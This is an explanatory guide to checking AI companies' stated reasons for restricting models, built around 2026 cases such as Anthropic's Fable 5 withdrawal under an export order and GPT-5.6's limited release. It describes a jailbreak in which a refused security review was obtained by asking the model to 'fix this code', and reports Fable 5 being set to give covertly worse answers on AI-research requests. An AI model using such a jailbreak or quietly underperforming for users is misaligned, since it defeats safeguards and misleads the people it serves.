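# How to check an AI company's stated reason for restricting a model

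## Access restrictions and the reasons companies give for them

An access restriction is any decision that keeps some or all people from using an artificial intelligence model. AI companies restrict access fairly often and usually publish an explanation, called the stated reason. Its accuracy matters to outsiders. If Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, keeps a model from the public because the model can break into computers, then banks and hospitals should probably hurry to repair their software. If the company merely lacks the chips to serve everyone, banks and hospitals have learned much less about how vulnerable they are. Few people outside a company can watch it decide, but anyone can compare its stated reason with dated records, statements by officials, independent reporting and technical tests.

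### Forms of restriction

The bluntest restriction is not releasing a model, either anywhere or in some part of the world. In 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold from the European Union a version of its Llama model that handles images, video and sound. TechInformed quoted a spokesperson who blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Companies don't have to announce that they are withholding a model, so outsiders may learn of it only through hearsay. *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, mentions reports that Anthropic kept its larger Opus models for internal use in 2024 while it released only the smaller Sonnet ones.

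In a limited release, a company gives a model only to chosen organisations. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, counts GPT-5.5 Cyber among several models that reached only selected users in the first five months of 2026. In a withdrawal, a company removes access to a model that people already use, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after launching it.

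A company can also leave a model open to everyone but block some of its uses. In January 2026, the social network X stopped its chatbot Grok from making images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", DW reported. When Fable 5's filters detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Anthropic promised to tell the user each time.

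Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had set the model to give worse answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling users when this happened. Anthropic disclosed the restriction in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests, and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers and developers protested, the company apologised and made the restriction visible. Hidden restrictions make a company's stated reason harder to check, because a user who gets a poor answer cannot tell a deliberate limit from an ordinary failure.

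A company can combine these forms of restriction. Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with blocks, and to a small group as Claude Mythos 5, with some of the blocks removed. An older Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, reached EU users of the web app 71 days late, by GovAI's count, but software developers in the EU got it at the same time as Americans. So it helps to establish who could not do what, and between which dates, before checking the company's stated reason.

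### The usual reasons

Danger is the reason that gets the most attention. The company says the model could help someone do serious harm, typically by attacking computer systems or making a biological weapon. Anthropic gave this reason for most of the blocks in Fable 5. Companies that cite danger often also propose a remedy, which implies when the restriction should end. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, who attributed the timing of Fable 5's release to "us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails".

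Another common reason is a government order or request. A company must follow an order but can, at least on paper, decline a request. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that OpenAI described the limits on its GPT-5.6 models as voluntary, unlike the export order that had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 two weeks earlier. Coming so soon after that order, a government request puts more pressure on a company than the word "request" suggests.

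Companies also cite a shortage of computing capacity. Every answer from a large model uses time on expensive chips, and a company may not have enough of them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to drop the model from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it "when sufficient capacity allows". OpenAI gave a similar reason for limiting a very fast version of GPT-5.6 that runs on hardware from the chip company Cerebras. Capacity limits are real, but companies also choose how to use the capacity they have. From 20 July, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its more expensive subscription plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed the change to competition from GPT-5.6 and wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training new models to free up capacity. If this one observer's inference is right, the shortage partly reflected Anthropic's priorities.

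Companies cite the law as a reason most often in Europe. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the conduct of large technology firms, for keeping its new assistant off European iPhones and iPads. A European Commission spokesman called the decision "Apple's and Apple's only" and denied that anything in the act prevented the release, according to Newsday (2026). Both sides agree that they did not reach a deal, but they dispute whether the law or Apple caused the delay.

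GovAI's researchers tried to count how often regulation is the main reason a model is released late or not at all in the EU or the UK. Among 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, they found 68 such cases. They attributed 56 mainly, "though not necessarily" solely, to regulation, and nine to other causes such as computing capacity, language support or an unfinished product. The researchers worked from public sources and call these attributions tentative. That caution seems right, since a company's own explanation is often the main public source.

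Companies seldom cite commercial advantage as a reason for restricting a model, though critics often suspect it. They come closest to admitting it when they enforce contract terms. Understanding AI recounts that Anthropic cut off OpenAI and xAI, the company behind Grok, from its programming tool Claude Code, citing terms that forbid customers to train other AI models with Claude. More often, companies give a safety reason for a restriction that also benefits them commercially. Fable 5 also had a block against distillation, the practice of training a rival model on another model's answers. Anthropic argued that distillation could spread powerful abilities without safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that are supposed to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. The block also protects Anthropic's product. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the hidden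 limits on AI research strengthened the case that safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". His suspicion may be fair, but a company can profit from a restriction it would have imposed anyway, so the profit alone is weak evidence of its motive.

### Three restrictions from 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) justified the restriction by saying that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that the company wanted better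 safeguards before it released models of this class widely. Commentators soon proposed other explanations, including a shortage of chips.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and shut both off for all customers on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes the shutdown to a US government export control order that barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it in the same statement. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, and Mythos 5 was again open to a limited group.

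OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reported that about 20 companies got access, each with the government's approval. OpenAI did not name them, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the company was limiting the preview at the US government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called the request the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here, with a trio of options* (2026).

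### Three questions inside "can we trust it?"

People who ask whether they can trust a company's explanation are usually asking whether the stated fact is true, whether it caused the restriction, and whether it was the only cause. These questions can have different answers. The withdrawal of Fable 5 is a clear example because none of the answers is very controversial.

Anthropic said the government had sent it an order. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. As far as anyone can tell, the order also caused the shutdown. Anthropic said the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and it announced the shutdown the same day while arguing publicly that the models should stay up. It would be strange for a company to pull its best product three days after launch for some private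 reason and then campaign to get it back.

The government's order was the main reason Fable 5 was shut down, but it does not fully explain why American customers lost access. The order covered only foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The statement of 12 June explained the wider shutdown only with the words "to ensure compliance". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from 30 June, explains that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody.

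A reason for a restriction is sufficient if it would have led to the restriction by itself, and contributing if it played a part but would not have been enough alone. The same reason can be sufficient for one part of a restriction and contributing for another. The order was a sufficient reason for cutting off foreign users of Fable 5. Americans lost access only because Anthropic also could not check nationality, so for them the order and that inability were both contributing reasons.

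The reason for restricting GPT-5.6 is less clear. Besides the government's request, OpenAI gave a reason of its own. It could not be sure that its tests captured every way of misusing the model, and it cited "that uncertainty" as grounds for a phased release. The uncertainty alone would almost certainly not have led to a list of some 20 government-approved customers. Axios reported that OpenAI had not anticipated limits so severe, and the company said it did not want such a process to become the norm. The government's request was probably enough to produce the list. OpenAI might have staggered the release in some milder way without the request, but there is little public evidence on this. The White House disclaimed responsibility. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when and how widely to release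 a model. That statement is about legal power, and a company that is free to refuse a request can still restrict a model because of it.

A restriction can also have two reasons, each sufficient on its own. For example, a company might both fear misuse and be short of chips. In that case, proof of the shortage would not refute the fear of misuse as a reason for the restriction.

### How far a piece of evidence should move an opinion

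Most evidence about motives is suggestive, and the likelihood ratio is a rough measure of how strongly it favors one explanation over another. The ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

An imaginary company holds back a model and calls it dangerous, while a critic suspects that the company simply lacks chips. If exactly one of them is right and both explanations look equally likely at the start, the odds are even, or 1 to 1. The company then opens a big new data centre and keeps the restriction in place. Perhaps a company worried about danger would do that 60% of the time, and a company that had only been short of chips would do it 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3, so the odds that the company is worried about danger rise to 3 to 1. Among 200 such companies, 100 of each kind,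 60 of the worried ones and 20 of the others would keep the restriction, so 60 of the 80 that keep it, or 75%, are worried about danger.

The percentages are guesses, as they always will be in real cases. The exercise is useful because it makes people ask how likely the evidence would be if they were wrong. Evidence that fits both explanations equally well has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind, however striking it looks. People can multiply ratios from separate pieces of evidence only when the sources are independent, meaning that their errors do not share an origin. Ten news stories that repeat one press release count as roughly one piece of evidence. The two explanations also need careful wording, because a company can have several reasons. It is better to compare "danger would have been enough by itself" with "danger would not have been enough" than to compare "danger" with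 "chips".

### Where to start

A sensible way to start checking a company's stated reason is to break its statement into separate claims and judge how far to trust the company on each. The next things to examine are, in order, the dates, what governments have put on record, news reports (including those based on unnamed sources), technical tests of the danger, other possible motives, and what the company did afterward. OpenAI's staged release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 is finished, so it can serve as an example for examining a company's later conduct.

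The checks that need the least time and fewest resources come first. Reading a statement and comparing dates takes an afternoon, and it can rule out an explanation, since something that happened after a decision cannot have caused it. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes specialists, computing time and access to the model, which the restriction denies to most people. Later conduct is easy to observe but may take months to appear. The easier checks also show what the harder ones need to settle. With Fable 5, an hour's reading is enough to learn that nobody disputes that the government gave the order, and that the technical argument is about how serious a flaw in the model's safeguards had to be to justify it.

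## Splitting the company's statement into claims that can be checked

A company's statement about a restriction usually mixes facts, guesses and opinions, so it is rarely true or false as a whole. The first step in checking it is to list each claim separately, since one sentence can contain several. On 12 June Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow jailbreak. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a narrow one opens only a few blocked uses. Anthropic's objection is mainly an opinion about what the government should do, but it also makes a factual claim about the number of people. Anthropic may have meant that hundreds of millions of people had used Fable 5 in the three days since its launch, or only that they could have.

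### Six kinds of claim

Once the claims are on a list, it helps to sort them by the sort of record that could confirm or refute them.

Claims about when something happened are the easiest to check, because emails, server logs and other people's timestamps can confirm the time. Anthropic said the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, put the arrival just after 5 p.m., though they may have got the time from Anthropic. The evidence for when users lost access is better. In a blog post about Anthropic's statement, the programmer Simon Willison published the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a short message every minute that evening, which shows that his access ended at 9:59 p.m.

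Anthropic said the government's letter lacked "specific details" of the national security concern. Checking that claim means reading the letter, which was hard because it was an is-informed letter, a private notice in which the US Commerce Department tells one company that it needs an export licence. Reporters from Bloomberg and Reuters saw copies and described them differently. Bloomberg reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions (carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Reuters reported that he wrote of a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries would get the models (carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

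Both accounts can be right. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, says that one of the letter's two legal grounds was a rule about exactly that risk. So Lutnick apparently used the rule's terms to name a general danger, without explaining what about Fable 5 had created it. Anthropic's sentence is accurate because of the word "specific". But someone who read only Anthropic's statement would not have learned that the letter mentioned foreign military intelligence.

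Reports of belief are harder to check. Anthropic wrote that its "understanding" was that the government believed it had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Strictly speaking, this is a claim about what Anthropic thought the government believed, and it would be true even if officials had acted for some other reason. Anthropic's internal messages could show whether it sincerely thought this, but only government records or testimony could show whether it was right. A company should use this kind of wording when it doesn't know something, but the wording also makes a claim very hard to refute, and here the claim is about the central question of why the government acted.

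Anyone with the right materials can check a technical claim by repeating the test. The main material here is a report by Amazon researchers on how they got past Fable 5's safeguards. The report is not public, but Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. Her account is valuable, but Anthropic chose her as a reader, and she was campaigning to have the controls lifted.

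Facts can support a value judgement, but no record can prove one. Anthropic complained that the order did not follow a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Anthropic's supporters can cite the lack of a formal review, while the government's supporters can cite the fact that the law did not require one.

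Readers can check predictions and promises just by waiting to see what happens. Anthropic said on 12 June that it would share more details "over the next 24 hours". It published its full written account 18 days later, though it may have released some details sooner in other ways.

### The claims of 12 June

The table applies this sorting to eleven claims from Anthropic's statement.

| Claim | Kind | What could confirm or refute it | State of the evidence |
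|---|---|---|---|
| The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. | Dated event | Delivery record | Herrera and Nolan give nearly the same time |
| The order covered foreign nationals everywhere | Description of a document | The letter | Confirmed by the text that News Times quotes |
| The letter lacked specific details | Description of a document | The letter | Accurate, but Lutnick did name a general risk |
| The government believed it knew of a jailbreak | Report of belief | Government records, testimony | Anthropic stated this as fact on 30 June |
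| The government had given only verbal evidence | Dated event | Both sides' messages and notes | No public record |
| The flaws found were few, known and minor | Technical claim | Amazon's report, public severity ratings | Partly supported by Luta Security |
| Other public models could find the same flaws | Technical claim | The same test on other models | Anthropic later listed the models it had tried |
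| No tester had found a universal jailbreak | Technical claim | The testers' own results | True as far as is known, but incomplete |
| Anthropic had to cut off every user | Description of a document and technical claim | The letter, Anthropic's records on its users | Plausible, especially for Fable 5 |
| A narrow jailbreak should not lead to a recall | Value judgement | No record, though severity matters | Many security experts agreed |
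| The same standard would halt all new releases | Prediction | Later government decisions | Untested |

Some of these claims, such as "minor", need more explanation than fits in a table. Anthropic used the word for the software flaws that Fable 5 had found, but a hurried reader could think it described the jailbreak. Moussouris wrote that the researchers gave the model open-source code with flaws already listed in a public catalogue, as well as new code in which they had planted flaws. Catalogued flaws generally have published severity ratings, so anyone with the report could look up whether those flaws were minor. The planted flaws would have no such rating, and they were "previously known" only to the people who planted them.

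How serious the jailbreak was is a separate question. Moussouris wrote that Fable 5 refused when the researchers asked it to review the code for security issues, then complied when they asked it to "fix this code". *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that she considered the jailbreak easy. An easy jailbreak could worry a government more than a difficult one. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to unnamed sources, the technique gave access to parts of the underlying Mythos model that threatened national security.

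Anthropic's later work makes the word "minor" easier to test. On 30 June Anthropic proposed scoring a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily other people can find the technique. If Anthropic's account is right, this jailbreak would score low on how far it goes beyond existing tools, and probably on how many kinds of attack it helps with. It would score high on how easily others can find it, because the press published the crucial prompt within days. "Minor" could be a fair summary of all four scores, but readers of the first statement couldn't see what it was based on.

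The claim that Anthropic had to cut off everyone has a legal part and a technical part. The legal part concerns the letter, which required a licence before Anthropic gave the models to any "foreign person" anywhere. Anthropic described this as a directive to suspend access. A licence requirement is slightly different, but it had the same effect until a licence arrived. The technical part is that Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, which is easy to believe of Fable 5 because it was open to the public.

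The claim is harder to judge for Mythos 5, which only a few known organisations were using. Anthropic could in principle have asked each of them to keep foreign staff away from the model, though perhaps not in a single evening. Mayer Brown notes that when Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, he also exempted their foreign employees from the licence requirement. That suggests foreign staff were an obstacle for those organisations too.

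### The universal jailbreak

A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of blocked uses. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that no tester had yet found one for Fable 5. Failed attempts can make a claim like this more credible but can't prove it, and a single counterexample would refute it. The amount and quality of the testing therefore matter, as does any sign that a tester was getting close.

In its launch post of 9 June, Anthropic said that a programme inviting outsiders to attack the safeguards had produced no universal jailbreaks in more than 1,000 hours of testing. It said the outside organisations it had engaged had also found none so far on long tasks that a model carries out by itself. But it added that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, "has made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window".

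The two texts are consistent, since making progress towards a universal jailbreak is different from finding one, but the second is more reassuring. In it, Anthropic left out the institute's progress and the limit to long tasks, and listed UK AISI among the organisations that had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. A reader would probably have taken the institute's involvement as a good sign. Anthropic did say that somebody would likely find a universal jailbreak eventually, but it omitted the most concrete evidence of that risk. The 30 June post again reported that nobody had found one, without mentioning the institute's progress.

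This omission looks more like selective emphasis than concealment, because Anthropic had published the missing fact three days before the order and left it online. Comparing a statement with the company's earlier posts takes little effort and often reveals such gaps. To judge how much this omission matters, a reader would need UK AISI's own results, including how far it got, how long it took, and whether it kept trying after the launch.

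### What had changed by 30 June

Statements can be edited after publication, so it helps to check for changes before comparing them. Willison's blog post quotes part of Anthropic's 12 June statement as it stood that evening. His copy includes the words "We have reviewed the report", while a later version on Anthropic's website has "a report that we believe is the basis of the government's directive". The page has no notice of an edit, whereas the launch post for Fable 5 has a dated note about a small correction to a passage on gene therapy. The evidence for the change is a single early copy, but Willison appears to have pasted the text directly.

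The new wording is more cautious and probably more honest, because it presents the description of the document as a belief rather than a fact. It also exposes a possible weakness in the rest of the statement. If Anthropic read the wrong report, its assurances about what the report contained would not answer the government's concern. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from The Atlantic that describes the document Moussouris read as the White House's report. This supports Anthropic's belief, though The Atlantic may have relied on Moussouris or Anthropic for that description.

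On 30 June Anthropic named Amazon as the source of the report and gave a longer list of models that could find the same flaws. It also said that, in one case, Fable 5 had "produced code demonstrating how the relevant vulnerability could be exploited". On 12 June it had mentioned only that the technique identified flaws. Code that exploits a flaw is closer to an attack than a description of the flaw is.

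The two accounts don't contradict each other, because both can be true. They come closest to conflicting over Anthropic's earlier remark that the jailbreaks disclosed to it had led only to harmless responses or to "minor findings that provide no Mythos-specific uplift", where uplift means extra help for an attacker. On 30 June Anthropic said that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. If so, the earlier remark is also true of the exploit code.

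Anthropic may have known about the exploit code on 12 June and left it out of its first statement, or it may have learned about it later. It published that statement within four hours of receiving the letter. It then spent two weeks going through the report and other evidence with the government and Amazon, and somebody may have noticed the exploit code only then.

The evidence points more towards an omission. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had already reviewed the report, and in its later post treated the exploit code as part of what Fable 5 did in that report. Herrera and Nolan wrote that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic of the jailbreak, so the company may have had the details before the order arrived. Moussouris also seems to have received the report before the order. She wrote that the researchers had used several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts for testing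 whether the repairs worked. She also said these scripts "could be turned into proof of concept code" (a working demonstration of an attack), according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. A script can test a repair by trying to trigger the flaw, so Moussouris and Anthropic may have been describing the same code in different words.

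So Anthropic probably had this information on 12 June and left it out. It may have thought the code was trivial, missed its importance in the rush, or preferred not to mention it. The public doesn't have the documents that could help check this. A dated copy of Amazon's report would show whether the exploit code was there from the start, and the message that delivered the report would show when Anthropic could have known about the code. Drafts of the statement might show whether somebody removed a sentence about it.

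The omission mattered to anyone judging on 12 June whether the government had overreacted, because Anthropic had designed Fable 5's filters to block the writing of exploits. Including the omitted information might not have changed many minds, because Moussouris said the flaws were either already public or planted for the test, and Anthropic said much weaker models could do the same thing.

Anthropic also left an earlier demand out of both texts. Herrera and Nolan reported that before the letter arrived, officials gave the company 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or take the models down. Leaving this out makes the order seem to come without warning, when the government appears to have first offered Anthropic an alternative, though not a very realistic one. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress asked Lutnick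 when his department first raised its concerns and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to respond. They also asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and whether other public models had the same abilities. The answers would help test several of Anthropic's claims as well as the government's.

### When a changed explanation is suspicious

American courts have long dealt with this problem in employment cases. An employer accused of discrimination can answer that it had a lawful reason, such as poor performance, for firing or not hiring someone. The worker can then try to show that this reason is a pretext, meaning a cover for the real one. The US Supreme Court set out this sequence in McDonnell Douglas v. Green in 1973.

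An employee can show pretext by pointing out that the employer has changed its story. In EEOC v. Sears Roebuck (2001), a federal appeals court treated Sears's changing justifications for rejecting an applicant as evidence of pretext in themselves. People who acted for a real reason can usually repeat it, while people who invented one may have to replace it when it stops fitting the facts. But the Supreme Court held in St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks (1993) that a jury or judge who disbelieves the employer's reason may conclude that the employer discriminated, but does not have to. Courts tend to be much less suspicious of an employer that adds detail to its original reason than of one that replaces it.

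A company's explanation can change for many innocent reasons. The company may learn more or get permission to name somebody. A press officer may write the first version in a hurry and engineers the second. Lawyers may insist on more careful wording, and reporters may ask about things the first statement did not cover. Anthropic had two weeks to study the evidence before its 30 June post. It had also just settled its dispute with the government, which gave it a reason to be more conciliatory. On 12 June it had called the order a misunderstanding, and in the later post it wrote of a "constructive resolution".

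Replacing the main reason is stronger evidence of a false explanation than revising a detail. Suppose that in long disputes 60% of companies with an honest explanation later revise some details, and so do 80% of companies with a false one. A revised detail then favours the false explanation by a likelihood ratio of only 80 to 60, or about 1.3 to 1. If 5% of companies with an honest explanation and 30% of those with a false one replace their main reason altogether, a replacement favours the false explanation by 6 to 1. These percentages are invented, but any plausible ones would rank the two kinds of change in the same order.

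On both dates, Anthropic gave the government's order as its main reason for shutting off the models. Only its description of the jailbreak changed, becoming fuller and somewhat less flattering. This change is weak evidence of pretext, but it is a good reason to be careful with how Anthropic describes any other jailbreak in the first hours after the news.

Courts can make the parties to a lawsuit produce records. In a separate lawsuit, Anthropic challenged the government's decision to designate it a risk to the military's supply chain, and the government had to submit the file behind that decision. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge called the file "slim". But outsiders checking a company's stated reason mostly have to work with what the company, the government and the press choose to publish.

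## How much weight a company's own word carries

A company usually prefers some reasons for restricting a model over others. Caution sounds better than a lack of chips, for example, so a company might cite caution whichever was the real reason. Even a self-interested statement is evidence, though, to the extent that the company would have been less likely to make it if it were false.

Suppose 95% of companies that restrict a model for safety cite safety as the reason, and so do 80% of those that restrict one because they lack computing capacity. If both causes looked equally likely beforehand, a statement citing safety raises the probability that safety was the cause from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%, so a reader who was undecided should still be undecided. Not mentioning safety would be stronger evidence, because only 5% of companies that acted for safety would leave it out,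 compared with 20% of those that lacked computing capacity. That omission would lower the probability that safety was the cause from 50% to 20%.

Critics and defenders of AI companies mostly disagree about the 0.80, the share of companies short of chips that would falsely cite safety. If the risk of making a false claim lowered that share to 30%, the same statement would raise the probability that safety was the real reason to 76%. So it helps to ask how much a false statement would have harmed the company.

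Statements that hurt the speaker deserve more trust. American courts normally exclude hearsay, but they accept some second-hand statements so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them to be true. Anthropic's disclosure on 9 June that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak fits this description, because it made Fable 5 look less safe on its launch day. But a company can make a small admission to win trust for a larger claim, so an admission is mainly evidence of the thing admitted.

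### Talk that costs nothing

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a receiver who acts after hearing advice from a better-informed sender. The sender can say anything without penalty, the receiver can't check it, and both know that the sender prefers a somewhat different action than the receiver does. Economists call this cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender can still convey some information if the two sides' interests are close enough, but only in broad categories.

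In a simple example, a model's danger lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The public wants its precautions to match the danger. The company wants them 0.1 higher, perhaps because people assume a dangerous model is a capable one. The public can't trust precise figures, since the company would inflate them. Only two messages can stay credible, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the public sets its precautions at the average for the range it hears, 0.15 or 0.65. A company whose model is exactly at 0.3 would like precautions of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the messages. Companies with models below or above 0.3 do best by telling the truth. If the company wanted precautions 0.25 or more above the level that matches the danger, nothing it said would be credible.

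By this reasoning, a company's broad claim can be believable even when a more precise one isn't. If we have only Anthropic's word, its claim that Mythos Preview was unusually good at breaking into software is more believable than its claim that the model beat all but the most skilled people at this.

The result depends on the receiver knowing which way the sender leans. People disagree about which way AI companies lean, since a company might exaggerate danger to advertise its model or play it down to avoid regulation. The result also covers only a single conversation, whereas companies speak repeatedly and can lose their reputation. However, in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Sobel showed that a hostile sender may tell the truth for a long time to build trust, then exploit that trust with one lie when the stakes are high. A company's honesty about small matters is therefore only a modest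 reason to believe it about a large one.

### Signals that cost something

A claim is more credible when the speaker backs it with something expensive. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how this could work in hiring. In its model, employers can't see which workers are productive. One group produces 1 unit of value and another produces 2. A unit of schooling costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Getting that much schooling would cost the less productive workers 1.5 to raise their pay by 1, so they don't get it. It costs the more productive workers only 0.75, so they do. Employers can then identify the more productive workers by their schooling, even though in the model it teaches nobody anything.

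Schooling separates more productive workers from less productive ones because it is harder for the less productive. Even a signal that is hard to send fails if it is equally hard for everyone, or easier for people with something to hide.

People often treat a restriction as evidence that a company has a good reason for it, because the company gives up revenue, but how much it gives up depends on whether it has idle chips. A company whose chips are all busy loses very little by holding back a model, because it couldn't have served the extra customers anyway. Critics suspect that Anthropic was in this position in April 2026. Letting outside testers use the model and publish whatever they found would be better evidence, since it would do the company little harm if its claim were true and a lot if it were false.

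### What silence gives away

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) study sellers who can withhold information but can't lie, because buyers can verify whatever they disclose. The seller with the best product discloses its quality. Buyers then know that no silent seller has the best product, so they lower their opinion of all of them. That gives the seller with the next best product a reason to disclose too, and this repeats until only the seller with the worst product has nothing to gain from disclosing. A sceptical buyer can therefore treat silence as an admission of low quality.

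In practice, many companies with decent products say nothing. The argument that silence signals bad news assumes that disclosure is free, that buyers assume the worst when a seller is silent, and that buyers know the seller has the information. Ronald Dye dropped the last assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). In his model, a manager sometimes has no information and can't prove it, so investors can't tell an uninformed manager from one who is hiding bad news.

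Suppose the news is a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and managers have the news 80% of the time. Managers then disclose scores above about 31 and withhold the rest. When investors hear nothing, they value the company at about 31, which is the average score across managers who have no news and managers who are withholding a low score. A manager with a score of 20 therefore gains by staying silent, because investors value the company at 31 instead of 20.

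Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the theory in a laboratory game, described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent, and a receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more from higher guesses and receivers from accurate ones. Senders revealed high numbers and tended to withhold low ones, but receivers who heard nothing guessed too high on average. They became more sceptical after repeated feedback about the true numbers. Readers of company statements rarely get such feedback, so they are probably too generous about what a company leaves out.

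In a recent case, Anthropic filed a stock market prospectus on 26 October 2026 without full third-quarter results, and some people accused it of hiding them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, replied that the company could not realistically have prepared them to the required standard within 26 days, and expected them in the next amendment. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that they arrived on 2 November. Revenue had grown 47% since the previous quarter, but an operating profit of $974 million had turned into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic therefore had some bad news and also a good reason for the delay, which is roughly the situation Dye described.

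The same caution applies to the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5, which Anthropic described on 12 June instead of publishing. A reader who follows Grossman and Milgrom would suspect that the full text was less flattering to Anthropic than the summary. Reports that the letter mentioned foreign military intelligence give that suspicion some support, but Anthropic may not have felt free to publish a government letter about national security.

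### How companies explain their results

Economic theory can't establish how often companies slant the truth, but management researchers have studied a related question since the 1980s by reading how companies explain good and bad years to their shareholders.

James Bettman and Barton Weitz, in *Attributions in the Board Room* (1983), analysed the explanations in 181 letters to shareholders from 1972, a good year for the American economy, and 1974, a bad one. Companies tended to blame bad results on temporary, outside causes they couldn't control, and to explain good results by their own actions. This looks like self-flattery, but the companies may have been sincere. Managers plan for success, so when a plan fails, the cause is often something they did not foresee.

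*Corporate Attributions as Strategic Illusions of Management Control* (Gerald Salancik and James Meindl, 1984) examined 18 years of annual reports from 18 companies. Managers of companies with erratic results were more inclined than managers of stable ones to take responsibility for bad outcomes as well as good ones, apparently because they would rather look at fault than powerless. An AI company might likewise prefer to say that it chose to hold a model back than that it could not get enough chips, because a choice suggests the company is in control.

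Later work has mostly confirmed that companies slant their reports in their own favor. *Financial Reporting of Good News and Bad News* (2003), by Mark Clatworthy and Michael Jones, compares the chairman's statements of 50 British listed companies whose profits had risen sharply with those of 50 whose profits had fallen sharply. Both groups emphasized good news, took credit for it and blamed outside conditions for bad news.

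In *Are Seemingly Self-Serving Attributions in Earnings Press Releases Plausible?* (2014), Michael Kimbrough and Isabel Wang found that when companies blamed outside causes for disappointing earnings, their share prices fell less if more of their competitors also reported bad news. The excuse also worked better for companies whose earnings usually moved with those of their industry. Investors seem to check a company's excuse against how the rest of its industry is doing.

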